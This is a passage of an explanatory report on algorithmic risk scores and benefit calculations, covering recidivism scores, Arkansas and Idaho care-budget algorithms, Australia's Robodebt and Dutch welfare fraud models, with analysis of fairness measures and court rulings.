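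Wang and colleagues did not try to make their models fairer, because most methods for doing so would have made the models unreadable. Some methods transform the inputs before training, so that "age" or "prior arrests" no longer has its ordinary meaning. Others adjust the predictions afterwards, so that a defendant's points no longer add up to his score, or require separate cut-offs, which do not suit a model meant to give judges a scale of risk. Wang and colleagues thought that building fairness into training itself was the most promising approach but would need new algorithms.

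### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers have since developed such algorithms. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extended the method that Langlade and colleagues used to search for fair points tables and applied it to RisCanvi, a risk score that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. The data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and reoffending meant returning to prison for a new crime within five years.

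Singh and Castillo first used a solver to find an accurate points table. They allowed no negative points, so that a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation could never raise the score. They then searched among tables with almost the same accuracy:

minimise the larger of the gaps in false positive and missed-case rates, subject to loss ≤ best loss + 0.01

Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups defined by age, sex or nationality. This method searches directly for a model that is accurate, fair and interpretable. It can succeed because many points tables often predict about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity.

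For people released in 2019, the initial tables had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, against 70.7% for a complex boosted-tree model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders whom a model classifies correctly. The search for fairer tables reduced the largest gap in error rates to about 5 percentage points. Catalonia therefore had little reason to choose between fairness and readability. But the exact gaps need checking on later releases, because the initial tables' fairness may not be stable. Their false positive gap was 30.1 points on the training data but only 2.5 on the 2019 releases.

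The search produced 78 plausible tables, whose points often differed considerably. For about 30% of the prisoners, most of them near the cut-off, at least one table predicted reoffending and another did not. Publishing the chosen table would explain such a prisoner's score, but an official could still have no good reason for preferring that table to one that rated him low risk. The choice is therefore open to the charge of arbitrariness, which also applies to complex models.

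The models could have disagreed much more often. Suppose every model is wrong about a share *L* of people. In the worst case, the errors spread evenly, so the same share *L* of the models misclassifies each person. Two models picked at random then have a roughly 2*L*(1 − *L*) chance of disagreeing about any given person. If *L* is 35%, they agree only about 54% of the time. In Catalonia, two random tables agreed 91% of the time, because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

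Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 tables produces. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and argue that the institution rather than the prisoner should bear the consequences of an arbitrary choice. Compared with the initial tables, this policy cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. RisCanvi missed 84% of reoffenders. Some of the improvement in overall accuracy may arise because the training data included recent reoffenders but not people released in the same years who had stayed out of prison. The policy also makes the system harder to follow, since different prisoners get their scores from different tables.

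Even a good score may not lead to a good decision. According to Singh and Castillo, journalists have reported cases in which Catalan prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score with a written justification, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose release.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky gave judges its own risk score from 2006 and switched to the PSA in 2013. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the state, one of the first large studies of how judges use such scores, found that releases before trial initially increased, especially for people with low or moderate scores. Judges then returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring the scores.

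Release rates in Kentucky rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants, but Wang and colleagues report that the increases were similar within each county. The statewide gap opened because judges responded differently across counties. Suppose release rates rise by 10 percentage points in one county and by 2 in another. If 80% of white defendants but only 20% of Black defendants are in the first county, the overall rise is 8.4 points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants. No change to the points table would close this gap, though judges might close it by using the table more consistently.

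Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of felonies, with instructions that it should help lower the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But incarceration did not fall overall, and the researchers detected no improvement in public safety. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

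*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white. It also found racial disparities in the score itself. In the paper's simulations of full compliance with the score, racial disparities might have increased slightly, while defendants under 23 would have faced a much larger relative rise in incarceration. Judges may have seen defendants' youth as a reason for leniency even though it raised their risk scores.

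Judges elsewhere also often depart from recommendations. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, did so as much as 66% of the time. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites evidence that when judges override a tool, they more often favour white defendants and treat Black and Latino defendants more harshly. To make fair decisions, a court therefore needs to record and compare overrides as well as test the score.

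The strongest evidence on whether a readable score changes decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first hearings from its first year. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Otherwise the judge decided without the PSA. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go free on a written promise to return. The following shares of each group received a signature bond:

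| Group | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |
| White | 380 of 496 (76.6%) | 380 of 507 (75.0%) |
| Non-white | 325 of 447 (72.7%) | 325 of 441 (73.7%) |
| Women | 155 of 196 (79.1%) | 171 of 204 (83.8%) |
| Men | 550 of 747 (73.6%) | 534 of 744 (71.8%) |

The PSA had almost no effect on the overall share. People's later behaviour also changed little. Without the PSA, about 29% missed court and 28% committed new offences, compared with 30% and 27% with it. The racial gap shrank from 3.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but this small change could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points. Their fuller analysis suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for risky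 men, although it does not use sex as a factor. They treat this finding as suggestive because the data were preliminary.

The judge took some account of the printout. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it (standard error 2.0). Some decisions probably became stricter and others more lenient, leaving the total almost unchanged. The trial may also understate the PSA's influence, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases can learn which facts it uses and apply them in the other half. A points table makes those facts easy to learn. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County cases to examine how such design choices can change an experiment's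 results.

The trial compared a readable score with no score, so it cannot show whether judges would have responded differently to an unreadable one. Closer agreement with the PSA would not necessarily have improved judges' decisions, because Imai and colleagues found that its recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a community puts enough weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

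## Arkansas home care and Australia's Robodebt: benefit calculations people could not contest

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas set the weekly hours of home care for disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid. They assessed each person and used their own judgement, granting up to 56 hours a week of help with tasks such as dressing, bathing and cooking. The Arkansas Department of Human Services already used a computerised questionnaire to decide who qualified. That month it began running the answers through an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours as well. Judges can disregard the PSA, but the nurses could not change the algorithm's result. State officials said the nurses' discretion had allowed favouritism, though recipients saw no evidence of this.

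RUGs scored the answers to about 60 of the questionnaire's items, such as fever, weight loss and use of a ventilator, and sorted each person through a flowchart into a category. The state assigned a fixed number of care hours to each category. The algorithm was a decision tree, but it ran to about 20 printed pages. For some people, a score of three instead of four on one item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

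Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 hours of home care a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32, although neither condition gets better. According to legal case summaries by Midpage, recipients said the cuts left them without food, in soiled clothing and at greater risk of falling. The plaintiffs in a later case, *Elder v. Putnam*, alleged that about half of all beneficiaries lost hours. The state said that many others gained hours, but recipients complained that it produced no data on either the cuts or the increases.

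Patients asked their nurses why their home care had been cut, and the nurses did not know. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalls the nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer." He learned of the algorithm only after he sued.

The errors came out at a trial in October 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, who leads the research group that designed RUGs, to categorize Jacobs himself from her answers. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few.

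The company accepted blame for the cerebral palsy fault, but Fries would not call the diabetes omission an error, because New York uses the same version and he thought the choice between the two was marginal. His objection shows that an entitlement calculation has a right answer only once the state has settled on a rule, and Arkansas had published no standards establishing which version was the rule.

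Appeals did little to expose these faults. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. In internal emails, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, even though the department had not known about the coding fault. One official eventually argued for compensating them.

### What the American courts required

Marshall (2016), the federal ruling in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, barred the state from reducing Jacobs's hours without proper notice because it had not adequately explained the cut, but rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. A hearing officer had already restored Ledgerwood's hours because his notice was inadequate too. The state then began listing which answers had changed since a person's last assessment, and it brought back the algorithm. At least one woman whose hours had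 gone back up lost them again, so at that stage the right to reasons had gotten her a better notice but no more care.

Ledgerwood and six others therefore sued in state court on the different ground that the department had never properly told the public it was adopting RUGs. They also alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that the public notice had omitted the new method and that a letter had promised participants "the same services".

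The plaintiffs stopped the algorithm, but no court decided whether it gave people the right number of hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency had told officials it would not approve a subjective method, so the state could not simply return to nurses' judgement. In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says that the new system classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

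An Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, addressed in more detail what a person needs to contest a calculation. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received a yearly budget for care outside an institution. Around 2011 the state introduced a new formula, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. Officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes a simple calculation, in effect a points table in dollars. For one woman, K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a running total of $30,167.94. It then adjusted that total for her other needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet.

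The state's notices included a copy of this calculation, but Judge Lynn Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. Participants could see the figures but not why they had changed. Suppose an assessor decides, based on a relative's remark, that a man has become better at dressing himself. His budget falls, and the form shows a new score for dressing. Unless the notice mentions the remark, he cannot dispute it. An interpretable model therefore does not guarantee that people get a reason they can use, because the mistake may be in how someone arrived at the inputs.

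Participants also had trouble checking those inputs. Assessors took some scores from a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages, adding up ratings by hand and copying them onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Winmill found that this breached due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. The publisher feared losing sales, but the court could protect it by restricting who saw the pages.

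The formula itself was unreliable. The state had started with 3,512 past records, many plainly wrong, and could use only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula would give 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they never checked how many it did. Before the state abolished human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they examined. That is probably higher than the error rate for all participants, since people with inadequate budgets had more reason to seek a review. Winmill held that the formula's unreliability breached due process, separately from the poor notices.

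Winmill also doubted that reasons alone would help people who could not act on them. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. He ordered the state to make sure that a competent person had agreed to help each participant before it confirmed a cut. He also ordered it to define its appeal standard, "health and safety", in writing and to plan how to improve and test the formula. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state has still not introduced a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

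### How Robodebt created debts

Arkansas's algorithm was hard to follow. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme rested on a calculation that anyone could follow, and it harmed far more people. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, whereas the tax office held yearly totals. The department turned one into the other by division:

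assumed fortnightly income = yearly income ÷ 26

This is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
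| Income assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |

Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the department assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit and hid it. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The department would then decide that it had overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing.

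Averaging could also hide real overpayments. If she had claimed the benefit while working and reported only half her wages, her reports would have matched the average exactly.

Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later public inquiry, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. It also worked badly for casual workers, who include many people on benefits.

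The department sent letters asking people to explain the discrepancy. If they did not disprove it, the department raised a debt against them. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, the Law Society's journal, said this effectively moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might have to find payslips from a casual job more than five years earlier. The government collected the money by reducing later benefit payments, taking tax refunds, drawing on bank accounts and using private debt collectors.

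A gap between reported and averaged income was some evidence of an overpayment. Some people answered the department's letters with payslips that showed they had been overpaid. The department could reasonably have used the gap as a risk score to decide whose records staff should check. Instead, it wrongly treated this rough prediction as the result of an entitlement calculation.

By the time the scheme ended, the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

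### How an unlawful formula lasted four years

Australian law required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging broke the law.

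The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It found that the calculation was frequently inaccurate and did not follow the method in social security law. It also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 that agency found that two of the six, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). One had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four. It referred no one for prosecution, partly because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

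In 2021 the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement on top of refunds, and the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and victims used them to claim that officials had known or had recklessly ignored the risk. In June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) replaced the earlier settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more. No court tried the claim about what officials knew, but the judge wrote that it should have been clear by 2017, at the latest, that the government had no legal basis for these debts.

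### What comparisons between groups would have found

Suppose the department had checked whether Robodebt's false positive rate was the same for men and women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women who owed nothing had gone through the calculation, and 200 in each group had received a false debt, both rates would have been 20%. The scheme would have passed the check even though it had wrongly demanded money from 400 people.

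The false debts fell mainly on people with irregular earnings, who are not a protected group. A comparison by age might have shown more debts among young people, since many are students, but officials could have concluded that young people misreport their income more often. To tell false debts from real ones, the department needed people's actual fortnightly earnings, but it had left recipients to find those records. It could have found that the method was wrong by checking payslips for a few hundred people, without comparing any groups.

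In Arkansas, group comparisons had a better chance of detecting the software faults, because the faults affected people with particular diagnoses. But everyone in the program was disabled or frail, so an analyst could not have made the usual comparison between disabled and non-disabled people. The analyst would have had to compare people with and without diabetes, or use a method like that of Němeček and colleagues to search for the subgroup that had fared worst. Even then, a drop in hours for diabetic patients might have been intended, since RUGs was supposed to redistribute care. The analyst could have found out whether it was only by checking the adopted rule.

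The Idaho plaintiffs brought a discrimination claim as well as their complaints about notices and appeals. They argued that the state put limits on their budgets that it did not put on care for people with other disabilities. Winmill dismissed the claim because the laws for both groups set budget limits. His ruling was about the wording of the law, so it is weak evidence of whether the formula treated groups equally in practice. The plaintiffs still won changes to the system without proving unequal treatment, because they showed that it was unexplained and unreliable.

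### What an explanation would have changed

The case for giving reasons is strongest when a rule determines the right answer, because a claimant can then compare the rule with her own circumstances. The woman in the Robodebt example knows which months she worked, so she would have seen the mistake at once if a letter had told her "we divided your yearly pay by 26". Deepak and colleagues fall back on giving up interpretability to keep fairness, but that is unnecessary here because the letter would not have reduced fairness.

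Fries rejects the idea that patients need to understand the algorithm. He compares it to his washing machine, which is also complicated, and thinks a more detailed calculation serves the public better. But the owner of a washing machine can tell whether it works by checking that the clothes are clean. A patient who receives 32 hours of care can tell that it is too little for her, but not whether the state applied its own rule correctly.

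The explanation also has to describe the calculation the software actually performs. If Arkansas had written its letters from a manual for the version it meant to use, a patient with diabetes would have read that her diabetes counted. Such a letter would have been the kind of after-the-fact explanation Rudin warns about, and would have concealed the fault. De Liban found the fault by having an expert redo the calculation and compare the results, which required the rule, Jacobs's answers and what he described as hundreds of hours of work.

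Explaining the decision does not change the rule, however. Even a perfect letter could not have added an hour to any of the RUGs categories, because legislators and officials decide how much care to fund. In Australia, critics were publicly attacking averaging by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, yet the government kept using the method for other people. Tech Policy Press describes the same problem in American home care, where the algorithm stays the same for everyone else when one person wins an appeal.

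An honest explanation to Cabinet in 2015 or to the Ombudsman in 2017 might have been the most valuable one in the Robodebt case, since either could have helped to stop the scheme for everyone, whereas recipients could at best have cancelled their own debts. The Royal Commission also recommended disclosure to people outside government. According to Information Age, it called for agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions and for audits of the systems' fairness and bias. The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised to consider a legal framework and an auditing body. After the commission reported, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* warned that debt letters still gave people little information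 about why or how they had come to owe money.

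## Dutch welfare fraud scoring, from the childcare benefits scandal to Amsterdam's Smart Check

Robodebt turned a rough prediction into a debt, whereas Dutch agencies have mostly used predictions only to choose which benefit claims their staff should check. To avoid repeating the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems, Amsterdam tried to build a risk score that was both readable and fair. The city disclosed enough for outsiders to study how the score failed.

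### The childcare benefits scandal, SyRI and Rotterdam

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used a risk model every month to select claims for employees to check before payment. Training the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims produced a scorecard with points for dozens of indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. One indicator was whether the parent was Dutch, which made a difference of nine points on the May 2018 scorecard, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the country's data protection authority.

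A scorecard is easy to follow, but the employees who checked the claims could not see which indicators had raised a score, so they could not have told a parent why they were checking her claim. Until the end of 2019, they could stop the benefit and demand repayment if some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned in 2021. It is unclear how much the model contributed, since the administration also investigated whole childcare organisations.

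The data protection authority found the nationality indicator discriminatory, and also unlawful because the administration could have managed with less intrusive data. It later fined the administration €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The administration had already removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

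In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister reported a later analysis of about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019 and employees had then checked (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a larger share of this group than of all recipients. The model also used the time since a person had received a citizen number to indicate how long they had been in the country, so removing the nationality question alone would have left a proxy for nationality. The minister concluded that the administration should not have used the model in this form.

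SyRI, or System Risk Indication, linked records from tax offices, benefit agencies and municipalities to look for fraud. When campaign groups sued, the state told the court that SyRI applied a simple decision tree, gave points for each risk indicator and passed on cases above a cut-off. If that was true, SyRI may have been interpretable. But the state would not disclose the indicators even to the judges, because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The state also had no legal duty to tell people it had filed a risk report about them.

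The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check the system. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a danger that it would pick people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards against this were adequate, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

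The judges also objected to the amount of data involved. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) stresses that the ruling depends on the circumstances of the case and settles little about fraud detection in general. ESCR-Net reports that the state did not appeal and that the court declined to order it to disclose the risk models, so the ruling ended SyRI without establishing whether it had been fair.

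Rotterdam's model was too complex to read. It combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The reporters scored every record twice, once as a man and once as a woman, keeping everything else the same, and ran similar tests on the other inputs. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch.

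The reporters could not compare false positive rates because they did not have investigation results by group. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. Its code included a test for whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city never used the test. Rotterdam said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias that the city could not remove.

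### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and may send it to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit their home without warning. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

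In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to. In one document, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

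The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a value for each factor, so that staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was a protected trait such as gender or nationality. The designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, although they knew other features might be linked to protected groups.

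Applications that Smart Check scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had looked only at people whom somebody already suspected, so the records did not represent ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

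### Who the first model treated worse

Lighthouse Reports obtained counts of right and wrong flags for the first version of the model. They give different answers about which nationality it treated worse:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
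| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants. Among applicants whose applications were in order, it was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, so an official who looked only at precision (the share of flags that were correct) would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

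The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates. These follow from the table, since:

share of the whole group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For non-Dutch applicants, dividing 17.68 by 43.88 gives 40%, the share whose applications needed no investigation. The same calculation gives 53% for Dutch applicants. The base rates, or shares that did need investigation, were therefore 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Caseworkers usually flagged only 7% of applicants, so the cases behind these figures are very unlikely to have been typical applications.

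The city decided to equalise the percentage of all members of each group whom it wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of investigating people who had done nothing wrong evenly across groups. They rejected another fairness measure, the percentage of flags that were wrong, because they thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

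This measure has a practical advantage over the false positive rate because the city could calculate it in normal use from the number of applicants in each group and the results of its investigations.

But even if the city had reduced wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.70% of the group, the same share as for Dutch applicants, non-Dutch people who had made no mistake would still have been at greater risk of a wrong flag. Only 40% of the non-Dutch group had applications that were in order, so these people's risk would have been 34%, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

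The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

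The caseworkers' bias might even have caused the model's. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply for welfare, and 60 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers who are quicker to suspect Dutch applicants investigate 100 of them but only 75 non-Dutch applicants, and find 45 errors in each group. The records show errors in 45% of Dutch cases and 60% of non-Dutch ones, although the groups are equally likely to make errors. A model trained on these records would treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk.

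### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used a technique called reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

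For example, imagine 1,000 past cases, half of them Western and half non-Western. Investigators considered 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones worth investigating. The weights are then:

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 cases, weight 1.25 | 300 cases, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 300 cases, weight 0.83 | 200 cases, weight 1.25 |

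After weighting, each cell counts as 250 cases, so non-Western nationality is no longer associated with higher risk in the data. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights in the same pattern. The model could stay as readable as before because the city changed the training data rather than the model's form.

The standard reweighting formula pushes a model towards equal flagging rates, which was not the measure the city had chosen. It can also move errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets with base rates of 7% to 14%. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement. Overall accuracy hardly changed,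 so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

Ionescu and colleagues focused mainly on medicine, where the harm comes from missing a patient who needs care. In fraud detection, the corresponding danger is that reweighting leads to more wrong flags in the group with the lower base rate, which in Amsterdam's data was Dutch applicants.

The method seemed to work in testing. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

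However, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected when base rates differ. It did not remove the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct. Lighthouse also found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

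Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about side effects. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly overall but still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. A developer can search for such subgroups, as Němeček and colleagues did, but they soon become too small to measure. Five yes-or-no traits divide people into 32 groups, so a trial with 1,600 applicants would average 50 people per group.

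### The 2023 pilot

The city then used Smart Check on real applications for about three months in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and failed on both fairness and efficiency.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The city had expected fewer investigations, but the number rose, and the model was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

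Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted perhaps another year to test and improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

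### Why the bias changed direction

The rise in investigations has a likely explanation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because errors were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Suppose the model learned this from data in which half the cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of new applications are. If the features separate good and bad applications equally well in both, the odds become:

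(7 / 93) × 1.27 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

An applicant just above the threshold would then have only a one-in-eleven chance of needing an investigation. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer applicants, but it would have had to test for bias again, because a higher threshold might reduce flags more for one group than for another.

A low threshold does not explain why different groups were now worse off. Reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the change by nationality, since it made the model less likely to flag applicants with features common among non-Western applicants. If it overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023, Dutch applicants would have received more of the wrong flags. But the earlier tests had shown no such overcorrection. Reweighting is also a poor explanation for the change between men and women, because the reweighted model was still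 biased against men in testing and became biased against women only in the pilot.

Something besides the reweighting must therefore have changed between the test and the pilot. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those in 2021 and 2022. Investigators may also have applied the vague label "investigation-worthy" differently once their decisions affected real people. A fairness test on old cases cannot rule out either possibility.

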